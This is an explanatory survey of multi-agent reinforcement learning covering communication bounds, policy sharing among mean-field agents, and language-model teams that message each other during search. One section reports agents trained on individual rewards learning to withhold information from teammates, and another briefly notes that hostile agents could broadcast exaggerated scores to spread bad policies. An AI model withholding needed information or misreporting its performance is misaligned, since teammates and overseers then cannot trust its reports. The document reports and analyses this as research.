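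In federated reinforcement learning, agents occasionally share summary statistics instead of their trajectories. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Federated Q-Learning*, prove that the amount of communication grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, T. Going from one million steps to ten million adds about as much communication as going from 100,000 to one million. They also show that this growth need not be faster for larger teams in tasks where the best action is better than the others by a definite margin. In the experiments in *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the number of communication rounds also grew logarithmically.

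### When identical agents gain from pooling

The agents in Lidard et al. and the first algorithm in Lancewicki et al. follow deterministic, optimistic rules, like the agents that did so badly in Parallel Chains. They can still achieve the √N saving for two reasons.

Repeated attempts have different random outcomes, so 100 agents that take the same action in the same state get 100 samples of what it does. The extra samples are valuable when outcomes vary a lot. In Parallel Chains, however, an agent learns nearly everything about a chain from one visit, because the noise in the reward has a variance of only 1, compared with more than 100 for the agents' initial uncertainty.

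The other reason is that the bounds describe long runs. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy gave their agents only one episode of Parallel Chains. If the optimistic agents could repeat it, they would have tried all ten chains after about ten episodes, and the initial waste would matter less as training continued. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives a regret bound that includes this kind of early loss. One of its terms grows in proportion to N, and the √N saving is guaranteed only when the length of training, T, is at least N times the number of features that describe the environment. Larger teams therefore need longer runs before the guarantee applies.

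Agents exploring in parallel may share the same randomness, as in Lancewicki and colleagues' example of drones that fly together in the same weather. Two agents that take the same action in the same state at the same time then get the same result. If all the agents follow the same deterministic policy, they take the same path, and 100 of them collect no more information than one.

Even agents that choose different actions gain less in this case. Suppose the first useful action takes every agent to the same randomly chosen room, and each room has its own set of levers to test. The agents can divide up the levers, but they can learn about only one room per episode. Lancewicki and colleagues use this structure to prove that a regret term of order √(HST) remains no matter how many agents there are. Their algorithm for this setting gradually rules out bad actions and makes the agents scatter at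 a chosen moment in the episode.

### How often agents must pool their data

A large team also cannot make up for pooling its data too rarely. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* divides learning into phases. In each phase, every agent runs one episode with a policy chosen in advance, and the team pools its data only when the phase ends.

With H phases, a polynomial number of agents is enough, because the algorithm can use phase h to learn what happens at step h of an episode. In each phase, it uses what it has already learned to find policies likely to reach each state at step h, then has agents follow those policies and try every action there. It ignores states that are too hard to reach.

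With r phases, where r is less than H, the number of agents must be at least of order

A^((H−1)/r) / r.

The proof uses the hidden sequence of actions described earlier, where a single mistake sends an agent to a dead end. Only about one in A agents will guess each unknown action correctly, so a phase with N agents can reveal only about log_A N further actions before no agents are left on the right path.

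The table shows the bound for four actions and 21 steps, ignoring constants.

| Phases | Agents needed in each phase |
|---|---|
| 5 | 51 |
| 4 | 256 |
| 2 | 524,288 |
| 1 | 1.1 trillion |

Reducing the number of phases from five to two multiplies the lower bound on the number of agents by about 10,000. Constants in the full proof divide the bound by 100. That still leaves more than 5,000 agents for two phases, but the bound for five phases falls below one agent, so the theorem rules out nothing there.

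With 21 phases, four agents could find this particular sequence one action at a time, as in the earlier example with six symbols. The general algorithm must handle random transitions and needs far more agents. Its bound is of order S⁶H⁶A/ε² agents per phase, where ε is the permitted error. For two states, four actions, 21 steps and an error of 0.1, this is about 2.2 trillion, before constants and logarithms. By the same kind of estimate, the best methods for a single agent need about 15 million episodes in total. Whether learning in parallel must require so much more data is an open question.

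The change at H phases is also gradual. A team can halve the number of phases by treating each pair of steps as one step with A² possible actions, which may require about A times as many agents. With four actions, that increase could be reasonable, but the number of agents needed rises quickly if the team keeps combining steps.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar limit for a single learner that must decide in advance when to update its policy. To keep regret near the best possible level over K episodes, the learner needs at least on the order of H/log_A K + log log K updates. The first term arises for the same reason as before, since with four actions, a million episodes under policies fixed in advance can reveal only about ten unknown actions in a row.

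The phase results assume that one algorithm assigns every agent's policy and collects all the trajectories, so the agents are not decentralised in either sense. Each agent has its own copy of the environment, with independent randomness and a finite number of states. The team must also learn the environment well enough to find a good policy for any reward specified later. A task with a known reward that guides the agents could be much easier.

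The agents cannot communicate during a phase either. This restriction makes little difference for the hidden sequence if they all move at the same time, because each must choose its next action before seeing whether a teammate's choice was right. If they started at different times, as in Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's examples, later agents could copy the actions that had already worked.

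## Passing policies through a network: large populations

Pooling data is simplest when each agent explores its own copy of the environment. When hundreds of agents share one environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the joint state space becomes very large.

In Benjamin and Abate's *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023), agents pass whole policies to their neighbours, so policies that seem to work well can spread. Two later papers extend the method to neural networks and to cooperative populations.

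### Responding to a crowd

The method relies on the mean-field approximation, in which each agent responds to the share of the population in each state (the mean field) rather than to particular individuals. With 250 agents on an 8-by-8 grid, 64 shares replace 250 positions. An agent's reward and next state depend only on its own state, its own action and these shares, so all agents must be interchangeable.

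If the shares stay constant over time, a policy can depend on the agent's own square alone. With five actions, such a policy consists of 320 probabilities, however many agents there are.

In a mean-field game, each agent tries to maximise its own reward. As *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the agent treats the population's behaviour as given. At an equilibrium, the agent's policy is the best response to the mean field that results when everyone follows that policy. In mean-field control, the agents cooperate, and the goal is the policy with the highest average reward when everyone uses it.

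The mean-field approximation treats the population as infinite. Under conditions that limit how strongly the mean field affects rewards and movement, the equilibrium policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium for N agents, with an error of order 1/√N, so the error bound for 2,500 agents is a tenth of the bound for 25. But Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that the approximation can be poor or uninformative if the only assumption is that small changes in the mean field have proportionately small effects.

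### How a policy spreads

Benjamin and Abate compare three arrangements. In all of them, the population learns during one continuous run, with no resets.

| Arrangement | Who learns | Whose policy an agent uses next |
|---|---|---|
| Central | One agent, from its own experience | The central learner's |
| Independent | Every agent | Its own |
| Networked | Every agent | Its own or one from an agent within broadcast radius |

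The central learner has much less information than a centralised critic, because it trains on only one agent's experience. The networked agents need no central trainer, but they communicate during training, so they are not fully decentralised in the strict sense.

In the networked arrangement, each agent repeats these steps:

1. It follows its current policy for a while, uses this experience to estimate the values of its actions, and updates its policy.
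2. It tries the new policy for a further period and adds up its rewards, with later rewards discounted. The total is the policy's score.
3. It broadcasts the policy and the score to every agent within a fixed distance.
4. It picks one policy from those it has received and its own, and adopts that policy along with its score.

Agents can repeat the last two steps, so that policies travel beyond the broadcast radius, but most of the experiments use a single round. The probability of adopting policy j is

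exp(σ_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(σ_k/τ),

where σ_j is its score, the sum covers all the policies the agent can choose from, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the agent favours high scores. Suppose an agent can choose between policies with scores of 6, 5 and 3.

| Temperature | Score 6 | Score 5 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
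| 100 | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.8% |

Benjamin and Abate start with a low temperature so that promising policies spread quickly. They raise it during training to keep a bad policy that scores well by chance from disrupting a population close to equilibrium.

The messages are far larger than MACE's single number per step. In the latest experiments, each policy is a neural network with about 180,000 parameters. However, agents send their policies only once per round of learning, not at every step.

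### A guarantee between central and independent learning

For independent learners, Benjamin and Abate bound the expected distance between each agent's policy and the equilibrium policy by

ε + O(1/√N),

where ε shrinks exponentially with the number of policy updates. The bound for a central learner is at least as good, and the bound for networked agents lies between the two. When agents follow different policies, their value estimates become biased. A central learner avoids this by giving everyone the same policy, and networked agents partly avoid it by copying one another.

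The position of the networked bound depends on the number of communication rounds, C, and the diameter of the network, d, which is the largest number of links between any two agents. If the network is connected and does not change during the rounds, and agents always adopt the highest score, the fraction of the gap that remains is approximately

(1 − 1/d)^C

when C is less than d, and zero otherwise. With a diameter of five, one round leaves 80% of the gap, two rounds leave 64%, and five rounds close it completely.

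This theorem requires scores unrelated to a policy's quality, such as random numbers, so the improvement comes entirely from agreement. It therefore does not show that agents benefit from choosing good policies. It also compares only upper bounds, and the three arrangements may not actually learn in the order those bounds suggest.

The theorem requires settings that make learning impractically slow. Even with more practical settings, the original algorithms made no noticeable progress in 400 iterations under any of the three arrangements. Benjamin and Abate therefore let agents store their recent experience and train on it repeatedly. This made learning feasible, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

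### Why networked agents can beat a central learner

The experiments also score policies by their estimated return, so better policies should spread further. Benjamin and Abate (2024), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, use this effect to explain how networked agents can learn faster than a central learner.

Each agent trains on a small, random sample of experience, so some updates are better than others. A central learner gives the whole population a single update, which is on average only as good as the average agent's. Networked agents produce N different updates and favour those with high scores. If the temperature is close to zero and policies can reach every agent, the whole population adopts the highest-scoring policy.

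A larger population has better updates to choose from, but the benefit grows slowly. For example, if the quality of updates follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 500 is 3.0 above. If the scores also contain random errors as large as the differences in quality, the highest-scoring of 500 updates is on average only about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean.

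The proof assumes that the population ends each exchange with a single policy, and that the scores rank policies in the same order as their true values when everyone follows them. The second assumption is doubtful because agents score their new policies while the others follow different ones, and because the score also depends on the agent's position. On a 100-by-100 grid with targets in the corners, an agent in the middle needs about 100 steps to reach any target, but the scoring period in the 2024 experiments lasts only 20 steps. An agent next to a target could therefore outscore an agent in the middle that has a better policy.

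Benjamin (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control*, accordingly limits the claim of faster learning to certain conditions.

### Experiments with up to 500 agents

| Year | Agents | Grids | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 250 | 8×8 and 16×16 | Gather anywhere; agree on one target |
| 2024 | 500 | 50×50 and 100×100 | The same two; spread out (100×100 only) |
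| 2024 | 500 | 10×10 | Push an object to an edge; evade a shark |
| 2025 | 500 | 20×20 | Two gathering tasks and four spreading tasks |

In the gathering task, which Benjamin and Abate call "cluster", an agent's reward rises with the share of the population on its square. In target agreement, each corner of the grid has a target, and an agent at a target earns more when more agents are there with it. Broadcast radii range from 0.2 to 1.0 times the grid's diagonal, and at 1.0 every agent can reach every other.

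In experiments from 2023, networked agents on the 8-by-8 grid earned higher returns than independent agents on both tasks. In the cluster task, independent agents hardly learned, while networked agents matched and sometimes beat the central learner at every communication radius except 0.2. On the 16-by-16 grid, networked agents beat independent agents at target agreement only with radii of 0.8 and 1.0. Benjamin and Abate attribute this to the lower density of agents, which leaves fewer neighbours within reach.

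In further experiments with populations of 25 to 500, the method generally worked equally well with 50 or more. This is consistent with how slowly the value of having more updates to choose from grows, but the plateau could have other causes.

The advantage was larger with neural networks. On the 100-by-100 grid, networked agents at every radius earned higher returns than independent agents and the central learner in the cluster and target agreement tasks, and they did better at spreading out. In the object task, they beat independent agents, and they beat the central learner except at the smallest radius. In the shark task, they beat independent agents and did about as well as the central learner.

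In the object and shark tasks, agents need to respond to a changing mean field that they cannot fully see. They count the agents nearby, exchange these counts, and assume the rest of the population is spread evenly over the remaining squares. Benjamin and Abate found that this worked almost as well as giving agents the true mean field.

Returns are a better measure here than exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain if it changed its policy and the others kept theirs. Independent agents often had low exploitability because they were scattered across the grid, so no single agent could find a crowd to join. V-learning's guarantee has the same weakness, since random play can also be close to an equilibrium.

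The comparison favours the networked agents in two ways. First, Benjamin and Abate deliberately used little training per update, which makes updates noisy and selection more valuable. Second, the networked agents take extra steps to score their policies, so comparing by iteration understates how much interaction they need. In the 2025 experiments, they used 20 steps per iteration for learning and another 20 for scoring, while the central arrangement, as described, has no scoring steps.

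### Failed updates and new arrivals

In 2023, Benjamin and Abate made each learner fail to update its policy half the time. When a central learner fails, no agent improves in that iteration. In a network of 250 agents, about 125 still produce new policies, which can spread to the others. Networked agents earned more reward than both alternatives in the cluster task, and learned faster than the central learner for long periods in the target agreement task.

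In another test, 200 agents joined a population of 50 that had already been learning for a while. The newcomers could adopt policies from experienced neighbours instead of starting their own search. With this sharing, their arrival barely disturbed learning in target agreement, and didn't disturb it at all with a radius of 1.0. Independent learners suffered a major setback, and the central arrangement took a long time to recover. In the cluster task, the independent agents' returns rose after the newcomers arrived, but only because there were more agents to stand next to.

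### When wider sharing does worse

*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) applies the method to agents that try to maximise the population's average reward. The agents estimate this average by exchanging rewards with their neighbours, and use the estimate to train their policies. But the agents score policies by individual return, because an agent that learns only from the average can mistake a bad action for a good one when the other agents do well.

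Two of the six tasks reward gathering and four reward spreading out. With one communication round, networked agents at every radius beat independent agents on all six tasks. They also beat the central learner on the four spreading tasks. On the gathering tasks, the central learner outperformed only the networked populations with radii of 0.2 to 0.6.

In the spreading tasks, however, smaller radii generally did better than larger ones. The difference was clearest in target coverage, where agents should divide themselves among four corners. Further tests support the explanation that too much copying can remove useful differences:

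| Change | Gathering tasks | Spreading tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds instead of one | Small radii nearly caught up with large ones | Radii of 0.2 to 0.6 did slightly worse in target coverage |
| Fifty rounds | Little further change | Little further change, with some lower returns |
| 90% of links fail | Small changes for networked agents | Several radii improved when forming a ring, but 0.2 did worse |

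Even with 50 rounds, every networked population still beat the independent agents.

Target coverage also shows that policies with the same score before copying can perform differently once the whole population adopts them. Before scaling, an agent that stays at a target earns −ln(m), where m is the share of the population there. Suppose one policy sends an agent to the top-left corner and another sends it to the nearest corner. With either policy, an agent alone at its target earns 6.2 per step. If all 500 agents adopt the top-left policy, they eventually earn nothing. If they all adopt the nearest-corner policy and start evenly spread, they earn about 1.4 each.

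The nearest-corner policy also shows that agents with identical policies can behave differently. Benjamin and Abate expect the benefit of having different policies to fade as the population grows, because a single policy is enough to reach the optimum in an infinite population, but the benefit was still visible with 500 agents.

The proof that sharing beats independent learning in spreading tasks assumes that any gain in a policy's basic quality outweighs any loss of diversity. This assumption is too strong if taken literally, because when returns change smoothly with quality, an arbitrarily small gain could outweigh a large loss only if diversity had no value. The experiments give better evidence than the proof does that some sharing helps.

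### Better exploration or better selection?

The agents explore through the randomness in their policies, with no novelty bonus and no division of the grid between them. This is a form of parallel search, because when one agent finds a good update, its neighbours can copy it instead of finding their own.

In the target agreement task on the 100-by-100 grid, an agent gets a reward only if it meets another at a target. If the agents stayed randomly spread out, two or more would meet at a target about once in 200 steps, but any particular agent would be involved only about once in 51,000 steps. The central learner trains on just 5,000 steps in the whole experiment, so it would have less than a 10% chance of experiencing such a meeting. This may explain why it hardly improved.

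The network's advantage over the central learner could therefore come from broader experience as well as better selection. A central trainer could have both if it collected all 500 scores and sent out the best policy, or if it trained on everyone's data. The three papers test neither option, so they do not show that networks learn faster than central training in general.

Benjamin and Abate give better evidence about selection in one of their 2023 tests, where they fixed the temperature at 100. Since no score could exceed 10, the best possible policy was at most 11% more likely to spread than the worst, so agents copied one another almost at random. In target agreement, networked agents did no better than independent ones. In the cluster task, networked agents still earned higher returns at several radii, probably because copying helps agents settle on the same place even when it does not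 favour better policies.

Returns in the 2025 experiments were also generally lower and more variable when agents almost always adopted the highest-scoring policy. Benjamin and Abate attribute this to errors in the scores and, in spreading tasks, to the loss of diversity.

None of the tasks requires a large group to succeed before any agent gets a reward. Even in target agreement, two agents are enough to earn a reward, which grows as more join them. If a door needed ten robots to open it, every policy would have the same score until ten pushed at once, so the scores would give no basis for selecting one policy over another.

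Like SEAC, policy exchange depends on the agents being interchangeable, because a policy's score does not show whether it would work for a different kind of agent. Benjamin and Abate acknowledge that faulty or hostile agents could also broadcast false information about their policies. An agent that exaggerated its score could spread a bad policy through the population the same way a good one spreads.

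## Language-model agents trained to divide a search

Agents that copy one another's policies become more alike, which can hurt performance if the task needs them to spread out. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to choose what to tell one another while they work. Each agent is a copy of a small language model, so its messages are ordinary sentences.

Jha and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, any agent can find the answer alone, and messages only help the team avoid repeated work. In the second, each agent holds a number that the others need. Adding agents makes the first task easier and the second harder.

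### One reward for the whole team

A team has no leader or assigned roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and cannot see its teammates' reasoning or results, but it can write to one teammate or to all of them. It gets a notice when messages are waiting and chooses whether to read them. The agents do not take turns, so an agent can learn of a teammate's discovery in the middle of its own search. Each agent can generate about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and messages count towards this limit.

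The team succeeds if at least one agent does. Its reward is then

R = 1 − 0.25 × (tokens the team generated / the team's total allowance),

and a team that fails gets 0. A team that succeeds with half its allowance therefore earns 0.875. Messages earn nothing in themselves, and they cost tokens.

For each problem, eight teams make independent attempts. The training method then compares each team's reward with the average of the eight:

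A = (R − R̄) / σ,

where R̄ is the mean of the eight rewards and σ their standard deviation. Suppose six teams earn 0.9 and two fail. The mean is 0.675, so A is about 0.58 for each successful team and −1.73 for each failed one. Training makes every token that a team's members wrote more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This method needs no critic, because the other seven attempts at a problem provide an estimate of the expected reward. It also does not assign credit to individual agents, so even a useless message becomes more likely if its team succeeds. Over many problems, however, only the behaviour that separates successful teams from failed ones should gain consistently. If all eight teams earn the same reward, A is zero and the agents learn nothing from that problem.

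All the agents share one network and train on data from all of them, which makes this centralised training by Amato's definition. The agents keep communicating after training, unlike those in most centrally trained systems.

### A maze with 391 rooms

In the search task, every agent starts in the same room of a tree-shaped maze. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, and each door opens onto a corridor that takes ten moves to walk. The tree is three junctions deep, so it has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 corridors and, with the starting room, 391 rooms. One of the 27 end rooms is the exit. The first agent to reach it solves the task for the team.

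The shortest route takes 30 moves, but an agent that walks every corridor and back needs 780 and usually runs out of tokens before finishing. Room names are random, so they don't indicate where the exit is.

If four agents could split the 780 moves perfectly, each would make 195. But they also have to walk to their own parts of the tree. *Collective Tree Exploration via Potential Function Method* (2023) gives an algorithm that lets N freely communicating robots explore any tree with n rooms and depth D in 2n/N + O(ND) rounds. The first term falls as N increases, but the second grows, so adding robots eventually stops improving the guarantee.

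The agents in this task use a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained it to imitate scripted explorers in a smaller tree. The explorers announced which branch they were about to search, reported branches they had finished, and preferred branches that no teammate had claimed. For agents that would train alone, they trained a separate model to imitate explorers that searched without messages.

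### The best-of-N baseline

If N agents search independently and each finds the exit with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Agents that trained alone found the exit in 38.7% of attempts towards the end of training, which gives a best-of-N success rate of 86% for four agents, 95% for six and more than 99.9% for sixteen. For tasks with graded scores, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) defines best-of-N as the expected highest score among N independent attempts, which equals the success probability when every score is 0 or 1.

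On new mazes, four of these agents succeeded 80.2% of the time, somewhat less than the 86% given by the formula, which overestimates success when p varies between mazes. Jha and colleagues also made the agents' choices less random in these tests than in training, which may have made independent agents repeat each other more.

### What the messages added

Jha and colleagues tested teams of four on 32 new mazes, with six attempts at each.

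| Four agents | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Team with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Team without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Best-of-four, from agents that trained alone | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Removing messages cut the team's success rate by 19 percentage points. With messages, agents also duplicated nearly half as many room visits as they did without them. Some repetition is unavoidable, since two agents heading for different branches may have to walk the same corridor first.

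But the team without messages is a weak baseline, because it did 10 points worse than agents that trained alone. The communicating team beat those agents by 9.4 points. This is the largest gain over best-of-N that Jha and colleagues report, but the statistical evidence for it is thin. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference this large if there were no real one, is about 0.03. Because Jha and colleagues made two such comparisons, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which doubles the p-value to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

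The same agents also worked in teams of other sizes, without further training.

| Number of agents | Communicating team compared with best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 points |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

The advantage with six agents remained after the correction. With eight or more, independent agents did about as well as communicating ones, because at least one of them nearly always found the exit. Communication therefore mainly reduces the number of agents needed. Four communicating agents nearly matched six independent ones, and six nearly matched eight. A single agent from the communicating team did worse than one that had trained alone, perhaps because it had learned to rely on its teammates.

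Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. The six attempts per maze measure how much results vary between attempts by the same trained agents, but not between training runs, so differences of a few points could easily change if the training were repeated.

Imitation also explains more of the result than reinforcement learning does. The communicating team had already reached 84.9% before it received any reward. When Jha and colleagues trained agents without the scripted examples, four communicating agents reached only 13.5%, compared with 15.1% for best-of-four. In this task, then, reinforcement learning mostly refined a way of dividing the search that the agents had already copied. A model of this size may be too weak to discover one, since *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) found that teams of larger models can gain from communicating without any such training.

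### Why agents crowd behind the first door

Every room lists its doors in the same order for every agent. This order matters because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, as *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) notes. If all four agents prefer the first door on the list, they leave the other two-thirds of the maze for later.

To test for this, Jha and colleagues sorted the mazes by which of the first three doors led to the exit. Teams without messages did worse when the exit lay behind the second door and much worse when it lay behind the third, where they succeeded only about half the time even late in training. The pattern was clearest in the teams that trained without scripted examples, most of which sent no messages at first. Their agents chose the first door on 99.9% of first moves. They found the exit in 28% of mazes where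 it lay behind that door, and in 0.3% where it lay behind the third. The optimistic agents in Parallel Chains all chose the same chain for a similar reason.

The success of the fully trained communicating teams varied by no more than 4 points across door positions. Jha and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents use messages to split up.

However, agents that trained alone did not crowd together either. They chose the three doors on 36%, 32% and 32% of first moves, and the success of best-of-four varied by at most 5 points. Randomness in their choices was enough to spread them out. The crowding therefore seems to come from how the team without messages was prepared. Its model had imitated explorers that chose doors partly by reading one another's claims. Without any claims to read, it may have chosen doors by their order in the list.

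The first round of messages does little to divide the maze, since all four agents announce a door before they read anything. About 40% of these first claims repeat a teammate's, roughly the rate expected if the agents chose at random among the three doors. With only three doors, even perfect coordination would leave one repeat in four. Only 14% of later claims are repeats. Most of the benefit probably comes from these later claims, which agents make when they finish a branch and have to pick another.

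Messages can also mislead agents. When an agent had visited every room in a branch, its report that the branch was empty was always correct. But some agents reported a branch as empty after seeing half of it or less, and 13% of those branches contained the exit. Teams succeeded 61% of the time when any agent had read a false report about the branch with the exit, and 89% of the time otherwise. Independent agents can't be misled this way because they receive no reports from teammates.

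### When each agent holds one number

In the second task, each agent receives a whole number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete list in ascending order. The task involves no search. An agent needs every other agent's number to complete the list, so best-of-N would not help.

Suppose that each number reaches a given agent with probability q. This means that its owner sends it, and the agent reads it and records it correctly. The agent needs N − 1 numbers from its teammates. If the transfers are independent, it gets them all with probability q^(N−1). Any of the N agents could be the one that completes the list, and the probability that at least one does cannot exceed the sum of their individual probabilities. The team's chance of success is therefore at most

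N q^(N−1).

For q = 0.8, this gives the following figures.

| Agents | Chance that one particular agent gets every number | Upper bound for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 100% |
| 8 | 21% | 100% |
| 16 | 3.5% | 56% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 3% |

In small teams, the bound N q^(N−1) can exceed 1, and then it rules out nothing. In large teams, each new agent multiplies the bound by roughly q, so it shrinks exponentially unless transfers become more reliable. Transfers may well become less reliable as teams grow, because if every agent sends its number to all the others, a team of four must handle 12 deliveries and a team of sixteen must handle 240, with the same token allowance per agent.

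Jha and colleagues used an even smaller model for this task, with 0.6 billion parameters, and gave it no scripted examples beyond a sample message in its instructions. Teams of four succeeded 1.6% of the time before training and 93% after training with the team reward. Another version, which learned by imitating its own successful teams, reached only 35% from the same number of attempts.

The agents had trained only in teams of four, but they then worked in larger teams. With eight agents, they still succeeded about 55% of the time, while the success rate of the version trained by imitation fell to about 2%. With twelve, their lead shrank to 18 percentage points, and with sixteen no version did well. This decline has the shape that the bound suggests, but it does not test the formula, because some of the failures may come from habits learned in teams of four, such as expecting three messages.

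Here the agents did develop their own way of communicating. Early in training, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, every agent announced its number to everyone exactly once. The comparison between eight attempts at the same problem helps explain this change, because while the pattern was still rare, teams that happened to follow it had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than teams that exchanged private messages. In most of the remaining failures, an agent received all the numbers but copied one incorrectly.

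In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, repeated this experiment with the same model. According to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), their teams of four improved from 6.6% to 82.3% over 75 updates, then solved 26 of 32 new problems. A second, smaller run reached 60.9% after 50 updates. The main result for teams of four therefore holds across more than one training run, although the level reached depends on how long training lasts.

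### Rewarding agents separately

Jha and colleagues also trained teams whose agents could send messages but were each rewarded only for their own success, and the effect depended on the task.

| Four agents | Shared reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the exit | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Collecting the numbers | 93.2% | 12.5% |

In the maze, an agent can earn its own reward by finding the exit, and reports from teammates help it do so. Jha and colleagues therefore see no conflict between the agent's interest and the team's. An agent also has a selfish reason to announce its branch, because doing so may keep teammates from searching that branch first.

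Agents have a less clear incentive to report an empty branch. The attempt ends when one agent reaches the exit, so only that agent is rewarded, and a helpful report could let a teammate get there first. The agents had already learned to send such reports from the scripted examples, and they still sent them after 200 updates with individual rewards. It is not known whether agents with individual rewards would start reporting empty branches without those examples.

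With the numbers, an agent needs its teammates' messages to complete its list, but its own message can only help them. Everyone would do better if everyone shared, yet each agent does at least as well by staying silent. Economists call this a public goods problem. A shared reward removes it, because an agent then gains when any teammate completes the list.

Late in training with individual rewards, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. But teams with these silent agents succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. The individual reward therefore favoured silence, even though silence made the team worse. By the end of training, nearly half the agents read their messages before sending any, and about three-quarters of failed teams had a member that never sent one.

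The agents that never sent a message do not seem to have planned to stay silent. They mentioned rewards or credit in only about 1% of their reasoning steps, and in nearly half of the steps they intended to send their number. Many received a teammate's message before they had sent it, stopped to read the message, and never went back to sending. With a shared reward, agents learned to send their number before any message could arrive.

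Larger models can respond to such incentives without being trained on them. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave language models a choice between answering a question of their own, for a reward of 0.35, and paying a cost k to find out a fact that a partner needed. If the partner got the fact, the team earned a reward of 1, of which the agent received a share α. Helping therefore paid off for the agent only if

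α > 0.35 + k.

With a cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needed at least 45% of the team's reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was slightly below the required minimum and always helped when it was slightly above.

Two of Anthropic's models helped more often when they stood to lose by it: Claude Opus 4.8 in 46% of such cases and Claude Fable 5 in 98%. Both had correctly identified which choice gave them more reward, and in some explanations they acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. An individual reward therefore does not make every model withhold information. However, Malenfant's agents were choosing under stated payoffs, whereas those of Jha and colleagues had 200 rounds of training in which silence earned more reward.

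## Communicating teams against independent attempts on open-ended problems

Jha and colleagues trained small language models to communicate. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues instead gave larger models a shared workspace and written instructions, with no further training. Because the agents' policies don't change, this tests information sharing during a search rather than reinforcement learning. Whatever an agent learns is kept only in its working memory and the team's notes.

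The results are still relevant to how much exploration is needed, because the agents have to discover by trial and error what earns a reward. Park and colleagues also report how many independent agents it takes to match a communicating team.

### A shared workspace with no leader

All the agents in a team run the same model and start on the same task at the same time. Each has private working space, but they share a log of findings, a list of ideas that failed and a record of scores. Their instructions are as follows:

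1. Claim a numbered slot by creating a directory. Two agents cannot create the same directory, so each gets its own slot.
2. Write down an approach and read the others. If an agent in a lower-numbered slot has already taken that approach, choose a different one.
3. Score every change with the task's own feedback and record the result.
4. Post findings with evidence, and spend some effort trying to disprove the leading idea.
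5. Adopt a teammate's approach only if its measured results are clearly better, your own approach is blocked or the run is nearly over. Even then, keep one real difference.
6. After three attempts without improvement, switch to a different kind of approach.

The software guarantees only that each slot has one owner. Agents could ignore the rest, including the rule about distinct approaches.

Park and colleagues compare a team of N agents with best-of-N, using the same model and the same allowance per agent. However, they describe these instructions only for teams, and some, such as the sixth, could also help an agent working alone. Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from better instructions.

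### Twenty-five games without rules

The main test uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games in which players must work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans can solve all of the environments. Park and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games, which have six to ten levels each. On each level, an agent could take up to five times as many actions as a human baseline.

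Each agent plays its own copy of the game, so an agent that clears a level does not clear it for its teammates, but they can learn how from its notes. There were 64 single-agent runs per game and 20 runs for each team size. The table gives the share of runs that cleared every level, averaged over the games.

| Agents | Best of N independent agents | Communicating team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
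|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Communication also improved the average agent's performance. The benchmark's official score compares an agent's number of actions with a human's. Single agents averaged 3.8%, while members of five-agent teams averaged 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents.

Nearly all the games remained too hard for either arrangement. Five-agent teams solved only four of them.

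| Game | Best of five independent agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 7.8% | 15% |
| The other 21 | 0% | 0% |

The strongest evidence for communication comes from LP85, which none of the 64 single runs solved. Those failures are reasonably consistent with a success rate of up to about 4.6% per run. Even at that rate, five independent agents would have only a 21% chance of at least one success, and reaching 65% would take more than 22 agents.

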